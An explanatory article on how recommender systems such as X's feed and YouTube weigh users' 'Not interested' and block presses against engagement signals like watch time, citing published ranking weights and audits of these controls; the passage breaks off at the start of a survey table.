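# When a user's explicit refusal should override engagement in learned preference models

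## What does it mean for a user's refusal and behaviour to conflict?

Recommender systems are programs that choose which videos, posts, songs or products a person sees next. They learn from what people do, and most also give people a way to object, such as a "Not interested" button or a menu for blocking an account. Usually the two kinds of evidence agree. But suppose a user marks sports-betting clips "Not interested" on Sunday, then watches ten more to the end when they appear in the feed on Tuesday night. The platform now has a refusal and a record of apparent enthusiasm from the same person about the same subject, and it still has to choose what to show that person next.

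Under-18s told the Gambling Commission, the UK's betting regulator, that gambling clips appear among sport, gaming and entertainment videos on TikTok, YouTube Shorts and Instagram Reels, often without anyone searching for them. The same problem arises with chatbots when a person asks one to drop a subject but then answers at length the next time it comes up.

### The basic terms

Such a system is built around a preference model, a learned function that predicts or scores what a user wants from data about that user and others. Meta's *Instagram Explore AI system* lists dozens of predictions behind the page where Instagram suggests photos and videos. They include how likely a person is to watch more than 95% of a video and how likely that person is to click "Not interested" on a post. Both predict what the person will do rather than what they want, and the betting user has supplied data for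 both.

An engagement signal is a trace of use that the system treats as a sign of interest, such as watch time, a click, a reply or a return visit. Tuesday's ten finished clips are engagement signals. A refusal is a deliberate act by which a user says they do not want something, as with Sunday's presses.

Engineers also sort the same material into explicit and implicit feedback. Explicit feedback is what users give on purpose to express a preference, such as a rating out of five stars. Implicit feedback is what a system infers from ordinary use, such as listening to a song. *Intelligent Algorithm Selection for Recommender Systems* (2025) describes explicit feedback as clear but scarce and implicit feedback as plentiful but noisy, since a click may be an accident and a purchase may be a gift.

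The line between explicit and implicit feedback is not always clear. Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, interviewed 34 users of Chinese platforms such as Douyin (the Chinese version of TikTok) and Xiaohongshu (RedNote). Twenty said they deliberately ignored or swiped past posts to teach the algorithm what they didn't like. In the data, these swipes look the same as swipes made out of boredom.

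Economists distinguish between revealed preferences, which an observer infers from what a person chooses, and stated preferences, which the person reports when asked or when giving an instruction. The two can differ. *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) describes how customers of the DVD rental service Quickflix put films in a rental queue and then watched them in a different order. Neither kind of preference is a fully reliable measure of what someone wants. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) point out in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that people misreport their wishes and that the wording of a question can sway them. Inferring preferences from choices, meanwhile, assumes that people have more time and knowledge than anyone does. Ashton and Franklin (2022) add in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*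 that people can only choose among the options open to them, and in a feed the platform picks those options.

Stated and revealed preferences can also differ without conflicting. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compared the declared interests of 698 news readers with their clicks. The category a reader clicked most was among their declared interests 77% of the time, compared with 62% when the researchers shuffled the lists of interests, but readers' other clicks ranged much more widely. Clicking on football does not contradict a declared interest in politics. The betting user's behaviour does seem to conflict with the refusal, because the refusal appears to cover what the user then watched.

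### What a refusal asks for

Whether a refusal covers the user's behaviour depends on what the user refused. In the narrowest refusals, the user asks for less of one item and of things like it. On YouTube, a user who marks a video "Not interested" can then say why. YouTube's *Manage your recommendations & search results* lists two quite different reasons, that the user has already watched the video or that they don't like it.

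Other refusals target an account. "Don't recommend channel" stops YouTube from suggesting a channel's videos, but they may still appear if the user searches for them or subscribes to the channel (YouTube, *Giving you more control over your Homepage and Up Next videos*, 2019). Blocking is stronger, and the people Li and colleagues interviewed used it only for content that offended them.

A user can also refuse a whole topic, which means wanting none of it rather than less. TikTok lets users adjust how often more than ten popular topics appear, but TikTok's *More ways to discover new content and creators you love* (2025) warns that these settings "won't eliminate any topics entirely". Someone who wants no betting clips has to use the keyword filters instead. Instagram lets people type in topics they want to see less of. According to Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your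 algorithm* (2025), one such request has applied across Feed, Reels and Explore since June 2026.

Refusals also vary in how long they are meant to last. On Threads, Meta's text-based network, users can post a request to the algorithm that lasts three days. One of Meta's examples, reported in PPC Land's *meta lets threads users boss the algorithm around for three days*, is asking to see less about a television show one hasn't watched yet, which is a temporary refusal. Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, wants platforms to distinguish between requests to reduce a topic, suspend it for a month, or block it indefinitely.

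Some people refuse the profiling itself. In December 2026 Instagram let US teenagers opt out of algorithmic recommendations and see only posts from accounts they follow, in the order they were posted (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens*). Adults did not get this option (Bell, 2026, *US teens, and only teens, can now opt out*). This kind of refusal doesn't target a particular subject, so a teenager who opts out but follows a tipster would still see betting clips.

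A person may tell a chatbot to "stop", which can mean "drop this subject" or "end the conversation". If they keep typing, that behaviour is evidence against the refusal.

The same label can mean different things within one app. In Instagram's main feed, according to Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system*, pressing "Not interested" removes that author's posts from the recommendations, and the system also tries to demote similar content. On the Explore page, Meta says only that the system will try to filter out similar content. So a user who presses it on a betting clip may have removed one tipster's posts from their recommendations or only asked to filter out similar clips, depending on the page, and probably doesn't know which.

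### Four explanations of Tuesday night

The user may have had a lapse of self-control. They might have decided on Sunday to keep away from betting, perhaps after losing money on the weekend's matches, then given in on Tuesday when they were tired and alone with a phone. In that case, the refusal was a precaution against such a lapse. This is plausible for gambling. *Gambling adverts on social media reach 2.3 times more men than women* reports that in 2019–2020, 30% of current gamblers in the UK reported unplanned spending after seeing a gambling advert, promotion or sponsorship. In *'I Battle With This Gambling Addiction Every Day'* (McCarthy, Pitt and colleagues, 2026), 13 Australians recovering from gambling harm said that finding ways to avoid gambling settings had helped them and that pervasive marketing had hindered them.

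A refusal of cooking videos should be read as a milder conflict, like the guilty pleasure Ashton and Franklin describe, in which a person likes something and wishes they didn't. They also note that a person with a guilty pleasure need not want to be rid of it, so it matters that the betting user actually pressed the button.

The mistake may instead have been Sunday's press. The user may have pressed the button by accident, or pressed it deliberately without meaning "no betting". Li and colleagues heard in interviews of people pressing "Not interested" on adverts and badly made posts. One interviewee said a person can enjoy fashion but not want many of the posts about it, and another pressed the button to get a more varied feed after a run of similar recommendations. In the same way, a user could reject one loud tipster on Sunday and happily watch ten betting clips by other people on Tuesday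 without contradiction.

People also change their minds, and a cup final on Wednesday might be enough to make them do so. Three of the people Li and colleagues interviewed had switched off personalisation on Xiaohongshu, out of concern for privacy or to avoid addiction, and all three switched it back on after finding the feed much less relevant and engaging. One said he had come to see that targeted recommendations saved him time. That sounds like a change of mind, but anyone who had switched off personalisation to avoid addiction wanted a less engaging feed, so switching it back on could equally have been a lapse. Still, all three deliberately reversed their choice in the settings, whereas the betting user only watched.

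Franklin and colleagues stress that behaviour often gives rise to preferences, so a feed that keeps showing betting clips after a user has refused them could create the interest it then records.

The user may also have watched the clips without wanting them. Trattner observes that people finish videos because they are frightened or are checking whether something is true. Someone who lost money on a tip might watch to see how wrong the tipster was, and a parent might watch to find out what a teenager has been looking at. YouTube allows for this kind of viewing when it suggests that people turn off their watch history while researching a school project on a subject that doesn't interest them.

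Curiosity and anger are harder to classify. *When Does a Recommendation Spark Curiosity?* (2026) describes a measure of curiosity that researchers checked against people's reported feelings and added to the recommender of a major video-streaming platform, where engagement rose. Curiosity can evidently drive viewing, but people often enjoy satisfying it, so some of those views were surely welcome. Many people deplore the heated tone of online argument but still engage with posts that provoke outrage. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents* (2024) offers several reasons for this, including giving in to impulse, which makes the angry viewer similar to the gambler who lapses.

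Each explanation calls for something different from the system:

| What happened | What the ten views show | Fitting response |
|---|---|---|
| A lapse of self-control | A pull that the user wanted help resisting | Keep the refusal in force, above all at the hours when the pull is strongest |
| A mistaken or ambiguous press | Which betting clips the user does like | Ask what the press meant, then undo it or narrow it |
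| A changed mind | A new interest | Lift the refusal, preferably once the user confirms it |
| Watching without wanting | Little about the user's tastes | Leave the views out of the profile, keep the refusal, and let the user find the clips by searching |

The log may look identical in all four cases, and some wrong guesses do more harm than others. If a system mistakes a lapse for a change of mind, it sends betting clips to someone who asked for protection from them. Mistaking a change of mind for a lapse is much less harmful here, because a willing viewer can still search for the clips or clear the old refusal in the settings, as YouTube permits. For cooking videos, the two errors are about equally bad. Asking the user would often resolve the ambiguity, but a feed that asked about every apparent contradiction would soon become very annoying.

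### Why the data favour behaviour

A platform that tries to weigh a user's refusals against their behaviour has far more data on behaviour. The app logs views automatically, and the user only has to watch. Refusing takes a decision and often several taps through a menu that the user may not know exists.

*You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (De Toni, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) measured how rarely users refuse videos compared with how many they watch, using a month of records from April and May 2022 on Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app. Only about 29% of users pressed "Do not recommend" or "Report" at least once. Among those who did, 60% flagged at most one in every thousand videos they saw, and more than 95% flagged at most one in a hundred. The median user watched 4,623 videos that month, so one flag per thousand comes to four or five refusals. A system that counted every event equally would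 give those refusals almost no weight.

People watched flagged videos for about the same share of their length as other videos, so a model trained on watch time alone would have missed their objections.

Many objections never reach the data. One of the people Li and colleagues interviewed swiped past posts she disliked because she feared that pressing "Not interested" too often would keep a post from someone who needed it. Twelve of the 34 interviewees had stopped using a platform or moved to another when the feed no longer suited them, and a platform can log a departure much more easily than the reason for it. The refusals that are recorded come disproportionately from people inclined to express themselves. The 71% of Kuaishou users who flagged nothing may have liked what they saw, or they may have swiped past what they disliked.

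Engineers have looked for other signs of dislike. Because explicit negatives are sparse, *Beyond Positive Signals* (2026) includes skips and rapid scrolling in its user model. These signals are plentiful, but they don't help with the betting user, who skipped nothing on Tuesday.

Stated preferences also do badly on the test that platforms commonly apply, which is how well they predict behaviour. Franklin and colleagues report that the industry has largely abandoned systems that draw on users' ratings because they were less effective at this. That is unsurprising, since past behaviour is usually a better guide to future behaviour than anything people say about themselves. But a person who refuses betting clips may know that they would watch them if the clips appeared, and may have refused them for that reason.

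## How do ranking systems weigh a refusal against engagement?

Large platforms give some actions far more weight than others so that rare refusals aren't lost among thousands of views. In August 2026, X (formerly Twitter) published the weights behind its main feed, which readers can use to estimate how much apparent enthusiasm it takes to outweigh a refusal.

Other companies disclose less, but Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2023 that Twitter's algorithm was the standard kind that most major platforms use to predict engagement.

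### From a few thousand posts to 35

When a user opens the "For You" feed, X first gathers a few thousand candidate posts. Some are recent posts from accounts the user follows. The rest come from a search of the whole network for posts that suit the user's past activity.

Filters then remove some candidates. X's January 2026 documentation lists filters for duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted, and posts containing words the user has muted. The last two filters act on the user's behalf. They are hard filters, which remove posts before ranking, whatever their score.

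A model named Phoenix predicts what the user would do with each post that is left. It is a transformer, the type of neural network that chatbots use, and was adapted from Grok, a model made by Elon Musk's company xAI. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the August code, counts about sixty predictions for every post. They include the probabilities that the user will like the post, reply to it, mute its author or press "Not interested", and how many seconds the user will look at it.

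The ranker multiplies each prediction by a fixed number and adds up the results:

score = sum of (weight × prediction)

After some adjustments to this weighted score, the system keeps the 50 highest-scoring posts, checks them for problems such as spam and violence, and shows 35. Phoenix learns its predictions from data, but X's staff choose the weights.

### The weights in 2023 and 2026

Twitter first published a set of weights in 2023. In January 2026, X released the code for a redesigned system but withheld its weights. Outsiders could see that a block counted against a post but not by how much, which heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* criticized. X published the weights on 13 August.

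The 2023 figures below come from *Engagement Weight Calculator* and Tweet Hunter's *Understanding the X Algorithm*. The August 2026 figures come from Antipov (2026), *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"), and Foreground Digital (2026), *X published the real rules of reach*. These two sources give matching values, but Antipov omits viewing time. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* gives the same viewing-time value as Foreground Digital.

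| Predicted action | 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Click on the post | only if the user then likes, replies or stays two minutes (10 to 11) | 0.4 |
| Each second of viewing | no weight | 0.004 |
| Copying the link to share it | no weight | 20 |
| "Not interested" | −74, for any of these three | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | as above | −58.8 |
| Blocking the author | as above | −31.2 |
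| Reporting the post | −369 | −234 |

In 2023, X used a single prediction for whether a user would ask to see a post or author less often, mute the author or block them. The weight on that prediction was 148 times the weight on a like. In August 2026, the weight on "Not interested" was about 86 times the weight on a like. The lower ratio doesn't show that refusals lost influence, because X had also replaced the model whose predictions these weights multiply.

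The change in how viewing time counts is more revealing. Narayanan welcomed its apparent absence from the 2023 formula, arguing that optimising for such involuntary signals promotes trashy content that people can't help staring at. That formula did reward the chance that a user would open a conversation and stay for two minutes, but opening it at least required a tap. By August 2026 every predicted second of viewing counted. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) reports that in October Musk said X was developing models to predict viewing and reading time better. The betting user supplied this kind of signal on Tuesday night. Anger can also produce it. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that a Stanford-led study found that X's feed wrongly treats outrage as interest.

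X often changes these weights. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread from about the start of December 2026, Mick tracked the weight on "Not interested" from −43.2 in August to −47.52 in late September, −52.272 in mid-October, −53.07 in early November and then −55.72. Mick concluded that "Not interested" now carries a larger penalty. Relative to a click, whose weight had fallen to 0.274, the penalty has nearly doubled since August, but it has dropped from 86 to 79 times the weight of a like, which had risen to 0.708.

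Platforms choose how much weight to give each signal, and the data doesn't determine those weights. Facebook, for example, once gave every emoji reaction five times the weight of a like, then cut the angry reaction's weight to zero in stages after evidence that it was spreading misinformation and toxic posts.

Outsiders also can't confirm that the live feed uses the published numbers, an objection commenters raised under Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. The code is still the most detailed public account of how a large feed weighs refusals against engagement.

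### Outvoting a refusal

Suppose Phoenix makes the following predictions about the betting user and a new betting clip. The probabilities are invented, but the weights are those of August 2026.

| Prediction | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.025 |
| Reply | 0.02 | 5 | 0.100 |
| Click | 0.20 | 0.4 | 0.080 |
| Viewing time | 60 seconds | 0.004 | 0.240 |
| Total | | | 0.445 |

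Leaving aside the other predictions, a "Not interested" probability of p subtracts 43.2 × p from the score. This cancels the positive total of 0.445 when p is 0.445 ÷ 43.2, or about 1.03%. So a clip that this user is expected to watch for a minute has its score reduced to zero when the predicted chance of an objection is just over 1%. That is a strong penalty, but more than half of the total it has to offset comes from viewing time, which counts without the user pressing anything.

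Suppose the model put the chance of an objection at 0.2% before Sunday, for a score of about 0.36, and Sunday's presses raised that chance to 0.8%. The score falls to 0.10. On Tuesday the user finishes ten betting clips without pressing anything, which changes both terms of the sum. The model raises its prediction of viewing time from 60 seconds to 90, which adds 0.12, and lowers the chance of an objection to 0.5%. The score is now 0.35, almost the same as before the refusal.

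The arithmetic only approximates how the real feed behaves. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* warns that how much viewing time contributes in practice depends on how the model scales its outputs. The break-even point also changes with the weights. If the August values for replies and viewing time still held in December, the new weights for likes, clicks and "Not interested" would lower it from 1.03% to about 0.77%.

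The clip has to rank in the top 50 candidates to appear, and there is no cutoff at a score of zero. A clip with a score of 0.10 will probably be left out on an evening when the user's other interests have produced plenty of posts with scores of 0.4. On a quiet evening, the same clip may reappear, even with the same refusal counted against it.

### Why rare actions get large weights

X's ranking formula multiplies each weight by the probability that a particular viewer will take an action. It doesn't count the likes or reports that a post has already received. After the August release, people divided 234, the size of the report weight, by 0.5, the like weight, and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X's engineers added a comment to the code the next day to correct this.

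The comment also explains why the negative weights are so large. According to Antipov, the average probability X predicts for a report is less than a thousandth of the average for a like. With equal weights, predicted reports would hardly affect any score. Even with a weight 468 times that of likes, they subtract on average less than half as much as predicted likes add. Twitter's 2023 documentation gave a similar reason for weighting rare actions heavily.

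According to Foreground Digital's description of the comment, each weight reflects both how much X values an action and how often people take it. The weights are therefore a poor guide to how seriously X takes each kind of refusal. Blocking someone is more drastic than pressing "Not interested", yet a predicted block carries the smallest penalty of the four, an oddity that Social Media Today also noticed.

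The betting user's refusal therefore has no fixed effect on the ranking. Sunday's presses affect the weighted score only as far as they change Phoenix's predictions for this user and the next clip. Phoenix predicts how likely the user is to press the button again, which can be low even when the user doesn't want the clip. Most users on Kuaishou, for example, flagged nothing in a month. The model has little basis for predicting a press from someone who dislikes betting clips but never uses the menu, or from someone who pressed the button last month, saw no difference and gave up. In both cases, the formula multiplies its largest weights by a probability close to zero, so engagement decides the ranking.

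### Blocked accounts and predicted refusals

If the betting user blocks a tipster, X removes the tipster's posts before Phoenix scores anything, so it makes no difference if the user watched every one of them to the end. X removes posts that contain a muted word in the same way.

The −31.2 in the table applies before a user has blocked the author, when the model estimates the chance that they will. Muting works the same way. The system therefore predicts the most drastic refusals on X before users make them and applies a rule afterward.

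"Not interested" has no such rule in X's January list of filters. It can still affect the feed in two places, since the search for candidates also draws on the user's recent activity, but at both points it is one influence among many. The practical difference for the user is large:

| What the user does on Sunday | What happens to betting clips on X after ten full views on Tuesday |
|---|---|
| Blocks one tipster | That tipster's clips stay out; clips from other accounts compete as usual |
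| Mutes the word "odds" | Posts containing the word stay out; a clip whose text avoids it gets through |
| Presses "Not interested" on several clips | Any betting clip can return if predicted engagement is high enough |

Blocks and muted words always apply, but they are narrow. A block covers one account and a muted word covers one spelling, while the user probably wanted to stop seeing anything about betting. The button lets the model generalise to similar posts, but whether those posts still appear depends on the model's output. A platform can combine the two approaches, as Instagram's main feed does with its own "Not interested" button.

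There is good reason not to turn every button press into a filter. A user may be objecting only to a badly made or repetitive post, which wouldn't justify permanently banning the whole subject. A predictive ranking system can account for this by weighing the press alongside everything else the user does, but it treats a considered decision to avoid gambling the same way.

### What happens to posts with negative totals

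If the predicted refusals outweigh the predicted engagement, the total falls below zero. X keeps the post but compresses all negative totals into a narrow band just above zero, so these posts stay in the same order relative to each other but rank below every post whose total was not negative. Scoring code from early 2026, reproduced in skills.sh's *x algo scoring*, already applied an offset step to the total.

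Keeping scores positive prevents an error when X later adjusts them. X multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75, and reduces the scores of an author's second and later posts by progressively more. Multiplying a negative score by 0.75 would bring it closer to zero and so rank an unwelcome post higher.

For the user, the band works almost like a filter as long as the system has at least 50 better posts to choose from, which it usually will with a few thousand candidates. But unlike a block, which lasts until the user lifts it, the penalty depends on the model's prediction. A post on the same subject can leave the band as soon as the model predicts a little more viewing or a little less objection.

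Other steps may weaken a refusal's effect on the feed. X raises the score of one post from a little-known account towards the scores of the posts in 15th or 16th place, which might help a small tipster's clip. X also stores up to 750 scored candidates for three minutes and can reuse them if the user refreshes within that time. A user who presses "Not interested" and refreshes at once may therefore see posts ranked by scores that X calculated before the press.

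### Training a model on rare refusals

Much depends on how well a model predicts the probability of a refusal. It learns from a record of posts shown to users, each labelled with what the user did. The model outputs a probability for every action, and training raises that probability where the user took the action and lowers it where they did not. Antipov reports that X trains on a negative action only if the post reached the person through the home feed. Otherwise a group could share a link in a chat, open the post and report it together to push it down.

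Nearly all refusal labels are zeros. With one flag per thousand videos, a model that never predicted a flag would be right 99.9% of the time but useless for ranking. Ranking requires accurate estimates of small probabilities, because in the worked example a 0.5% chance of an objection halves the clip's score and a 1% chance reduces it to almost nothing.

One person's record isn't enough to tell which of those is correct. Suppose a user has seen 100 betting clips and objected to none. This would happen about 61% of the time if the true chance of an objection were 0.5% per clip, and about 37% of the time if it were 1%. The model therefore has to use data from other people, and X says that a reaction mainly affects recommendations to people who behave similarly. If most users who pressed "Not interested" on a betting clip never pressed it again, the model will predict few further presses even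 for a user who meant it as a refusal.

X has also given up most of the rules that might have protected such a person. Twitter's 2023 ranker relied on hundreds of features that engineers defined by hand. According to the January 2026 documentation, X has removed all of them, along with most rules of thumb, and relies on the transformer to learn what is relevant from the user's history. That history includes blocks and mutes as well as likes and viewing time. A learned model can pick up patterns that no engineer would think to write down, such as a user who objects to betting clips only after losing weekends. But it also means that no one at X had to decide how long the effect of pressing "Not interested" should last, which instead depends on how the model has learned to respond to one press followed by ten views.

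A large recommender usually has one model to find candidates and another to rank them, and engineers have often trained the first only to predict what users will engage with. Such a model can keep fetching betting clips for a user who keeps rejecting them, leaving the ranker to push them down each time. In *Learning from Negative User Feedback and Measuring Responsiveness for Sequential Recommenders*, Wang, Halpern and colleagues at Google (2023) changed how the first model is trained. Let p be the probability the model assigns to an item being the next one to recommend. For an item the user enjoyed, training minimises −log p, which raises p. They added the term −log(1 − p) for items the user rejected, so that training lowers p for those items.

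The added term grows with the probability that the model gives a rejected video. At a probability of 0.001, the penalty is about 0.001 and has little effect. At 0.5, it is about 0.69. Most of the correction therefore applies to videos that the model was about to recommend. The Google team tried the method on a large commercial recommender. They also built a simulation that compares what the system would recommend to the same user after different actions, and it showed the system responding more strongly to negative feedback than before.

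Better training of this kind still needs examples of refusals, which are scarce. *Beyond Positive Signals* eases the shortage by adding skips, but a model that relies on skips will count ten finished betting clips as ten times the user could have skipped and didn't.

De Toni and colleagues (2025) instead proposed a method that works with any existing recommender without changing its training. It uses past flags to set a cut-off that keeps the expected share of unwanted videos in a list below a limit the platform picks in advance. The method removes videos on the wrong side of the cut-off, however engaging they might be, and refills the list with the help of videos the user has already watched. Unlike in a weighted score, extra watch time can't compensate for exceeding the limit on unwanted videos. However, the limit holds on average across users, so a platform could meet it while the betting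 user went on seeing betting clips.

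## Do "not interested" and block buttons work?

YouTube, TikTok and Facebook don't publish the weights they give to refusals, so researchers test the buttons by pressing them, sometimes many times, and counting how much of the refused material comes back. Three large audits have done this on YouTube and TikTok, one with volunteers and two with sock puppets (automated accounts). In all three, pressing a button usually reduced the unwanted material, but estimates of the reduction from YouTube's "Not interested" button range from 11% to 88%.

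None of the three tested blocking an account outright. The closest control they tried was YouTube's "Don't recommend channel".

### Mozilla's experiment with volunteers

The largest audit came from the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. Ricks and McCrosky (2022), in *Does This Button Work?*, studied 22,722 people who had installed a browser extension, and randomly assigned them to six groups. For five groups, the extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to every video on YouTube. Depending on the group, clicking it sent YouTube a dislike, a "Not interested", a "Don't recommend channel", a request to remove the video from the watch history or, as a placebo, nothing. The sixth group never saw the button.

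The placebo group makes the experiment informative. Its members also pressed the button on videos they didn't want, but YouTube never received their objections, so Mozilla could see what YouTube recommends to such users without that feedback.

Mozilla then paired each rejected video with every video YouTube later recommended to the same person, and called a pair a "bad recommendation" if the two videos were too similar. According to Mozilla's *Quantitative study*, only 6,147 of the participants rejected any videos, but their 30,314 rejections produced about 163 million pairs that Mozilla could analyse. Twenty-four research assistants labelled 44,434 pairs by hand, and a machine learning model trained on their labels estimated the rest.

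Mozilla's *Does this button work?* found that, among the hand-labelled pairs, "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of bad recommendations, removing the video from the history 29%, a dislike 12% and "Not interested" 11%. It concludes that even the best control stops less than half of what people have rejected.

Those percentages come from an unrepresentative set of pairs. For most of the labelling period, Mozilla chose pairs to cover a wide range of predicted similarity, so the assistants saw far more close matches than a user would. Tubefilter (2022) gives a bad recommendation rate of 22% for the best-performing control, which implies about 39% in the placebo group. Across all pairs, Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* gives a placebo rate of only 2.3%.

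A rate of 2.3% is still noticeable, because YouTube showed each participant an average of about 25,000 recommendations in just under seven months. At the placebo rate, a thousand recommendations after a rejection would include 23 that resembled the rejected video. If the hand-labelled reductions held for all recommendations, "Don't recommend channel" would leave 13 of the 23 and "Not interested" about 20.

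"Don't recommend channel" looks better when judged by whether it stops recommendations from the rejected channel. In the placebo group, about 0.4% of later recommendations came from the same channel as the rejected video. The figure was about 0.1% in the group whose button sent the channel request, though a user might reasonably expect zero. Mozilla acknowledged that some participants could have returned to the channel through search, giving YouTube a reason to resume recommending it, but doubted that this explained every case.

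Many participants thought that the effect of their objections wore off. One said of the unwanted videos that "eventually it always comes back." In a timeline Mozilla published, a user removed from their history a video about a grandmother who ate cookie dough for lunch and what happened to her bones. Over the next three months, YouTube recommended that video again, along with dozens of other medical horror stories with the same style of title. Yet when Mozilla compared the first week after a rejection with later periods, the controls' effect did not change significantly. The complaints are compatible with this finding, because a control that keeps stopping 29% of similar videos still lets through the other 71%, and the user remembers those.

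### YouTube's reply

YouTube responded that the buttons were never meant to do what Mozilla had tested. "Our controls do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints," a spokesperson said in a statement that 9to5Google reproduced, because such filtering could create echo chambers. The spokesperson added that Mozilla's report didn't take into account how YouTube's systems work.

The worry about echo chambers has some merit. In one of Mozilla's examples of a bad recommendation, a person rejected a Fox News clip of the presenter Tucker Carlson discussing Justin Trudeau, and later got a clip of Carlson on a different subject. That person may have been tired of Carlson, or only of Trudeau. But the worry hardly applies to another example, in which someone rejected live webcams from Ukrainian conflict zones and YouTube then recommended a video about the transport of dead soldiers. Nor does it explain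 why a channel should reappear after a user has asked not to see it.

Each side can accuse the other of paternalism. YouTube chooses not to remove whole subjects because it thinks this is better for the viewer, and Ricks told Engadget that inferring people's preferences from passively collected data is "a little bit of a paternalistic way to operate".

Tubefilter also cautioned that volunteers who install such an extension may not be typical YouTube users, and that Mozilla's browser competes with Google's. Random assignment makes the comparison between groups fair even if the volunteers were atypical, but the effect could well be larger or smaller among people who care less about their recommendations.

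### Sock puppets that only refuse

Mozilla's volunteers kept using YouTube as they liked, and some presumably watched videos similar to those they had rejected. Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024) avoided this problem in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* by using sock puppet accounts. They ran 140 in August 2022, and all but one finished. Each was assigned one of four topics: the alt-right, antitheism (atheists who campaign against religion), the political left or the political right.

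An account first watched 40 videos on its topic, for up to 30 minutes each, in what the researchers called the stain phase. In the scrub phase, it then carried out a single strategy 40 times. An account assigned to "Not interested", for example, loaded the homepage, pressed the button on the first video from a channel on its topic, and refreshed the page. If it found no such video, it only refreshed. The researchers recorded the top ten recommendations on the homepage and the top ten beside a playing video before the stain phase, after it, and after the scrub phase.

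The table shows what share of homepage recommendations belonged to the topic before and after scrubbing.

| Strategy | Alt-right | Antitheism | Political left | Political right | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Not interested" | 18% → 0% | 42% → 2% | 28% → 10% | 26% → 2% | −88% |
| Delete watched videos from history | 20% → 0% | 32% → 24% | 30% → 0% | 24% → 4% | −77% |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 28% → 10% | 44% → 22% | 30% → 16% | 36% → 24% | −49% |
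| Dislike watched videos | 20% → 4% | 30% → 10% | 24% → 28% | 32% → 16% | −45% |
| Watch neutral news instead | 12% → 8% | 34% → 22% | 32% → 18% | 26% → 16% | −38% |
| Open recommended videos and dislike them | 20% → 8% | 42% → 14% | 32% → 24% | 26% → 34% | −30% |
| Only refresh the page | 20% → 22% | 32% → 38% | 20% → 34% | 32% → 42% | +32% |

Each percentage is based on about 50 recommendations, ten for each of five accounts, so small differences between them mean little. Only the "Not interested" and "Don't recommend channel" strategies produced a statistically significant fall for all four topics.

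On YouTube's homepage, repeatedly pressing "Not interested" could outweigh 40 watched videos. Before the accounts had watched anything, the four topics made up 2%, 11%, 6% and 9% of their homepages. After the presses, three of the four were below their starting level, and only the political left was above it. Accounts that pressed the button and kept their whole history also saw a slightly larger reduction on average than accounts that deleted their watched videos one by one, even though deletion removed nearly all the behaviour that suggested interest in the topic.

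In the recommendations beside a playing video, however, no strategy significantly reduced the unwanted topic, and the share for antitheism rose from 40% to 48% after the "Not interested" presses. To keep the comparison fair, each account always loaded the same video, which was on the unwanted topic, when the researchers recorded these recommendations. Liu and colleagues suggest that the video being played affects these recommendations more than anything the account did earlier. They point to a 2021 audit by Tomlein and colleagues in which conspiracy videos did become rarer beside the playing video, but in that audit the playing video itself changed from one promoting the conspiracy theory to one debunking it.

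Mozilla also found that the controls had less effect in the sidebar than on the homepage, and offered a similar explanation: when YouTube knows what a person is watching, it can better predict what will engage them next and may give less weight to their feedback. A user who refuses betting clips and later opens one from a friend's link should therefore expect to see more of them in the sidebar.

### Why 11% and 88% can both be right

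Part of the gap comes from how often people pressed the button. Mozilla's participants who rejected any videos rejected about five each over several months, on whatever subjects annoyed them. Liu's accounts had 40 opportunities to press it in a few hours, all on one subject. If each press removed 11% of what remained of a topic, 18 presses would remove 88% of it. Presses probably don't compound this neatly, and Mozilla's 11% isn't strictly the effect of a single press, but the calculation shows that a recommender could respond weakly to occasional objections and still respond strongly to persistent ones.

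The accounts also behaved more consistently than real users would. During the scrub phase they watched nothing on the topic, so YouTube received no new engagement signals to weigh against the refusals. A Mozilla volunteer could reject a video and later watch a similar one. Such mixed signals may weaken a refusal. Opening a recommended video to dislike it had the weakest effect of the six active strategies, possibly because opening the video also registered as a click.

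The two teams also measured different things. Liu's 88% is the drop in one topic's share of the homepage, where the controls work best. Mozilla's 11% covers both the homepage and the sidebar. It is the difference between groups in how often later videos resembled rejected ones, in a sample that Mozilla had deliberately filled with videos that closely resembled rejected ones.

It is harder to explain why the two audits rank the buttons in opposite orders. "Don't recommend channel" came first in Mozilla's experiment and "Not interested" last, while Liu's accounts did much better with "Not interested". In Liu's audit, refused channels supplied no more than 2% of homepage recommendations in any topic after scrubbing, and nearly all the remaining videos on the topic came from channels not yet refused. Someone who wants to be rid of a whole political movement therefore has to refuse its channels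 one at a time. Someone annoyed by a single channel may need only one press, and Mozilla's measure would count every later video from that channel as a success or a failure. This can't be the full explanation, because the channel button still did best when Mozilla looked only at pairs of videos from different channels. Mozilla guessed that YouTube treats the channel button as a stronger signal.

Liu's results also complicate YouTube's reply. Even if YouTube has no topic filter, a user who keeps pressing "Not interested" can nearly create one, even for a political viewpoint. Liu and colleagues share some of YouTube's concern and warn that people could use the buttons to shut out opinions they would be better off hearing.

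### Few people find the button that works best

Liu and colleagues also surveyed 300 American adults who used YouTube, 274 of whom passed the attention checks. They adjusted the results to match the age and sex of YouTube's adult users in the United States. They showed people screenshots of each control and asked whether they had known about it.

| Control | Knew it existed | Had used it against unwanted recommendations | Rated effectiveness (1 to 5) |
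|---|---|---|---|
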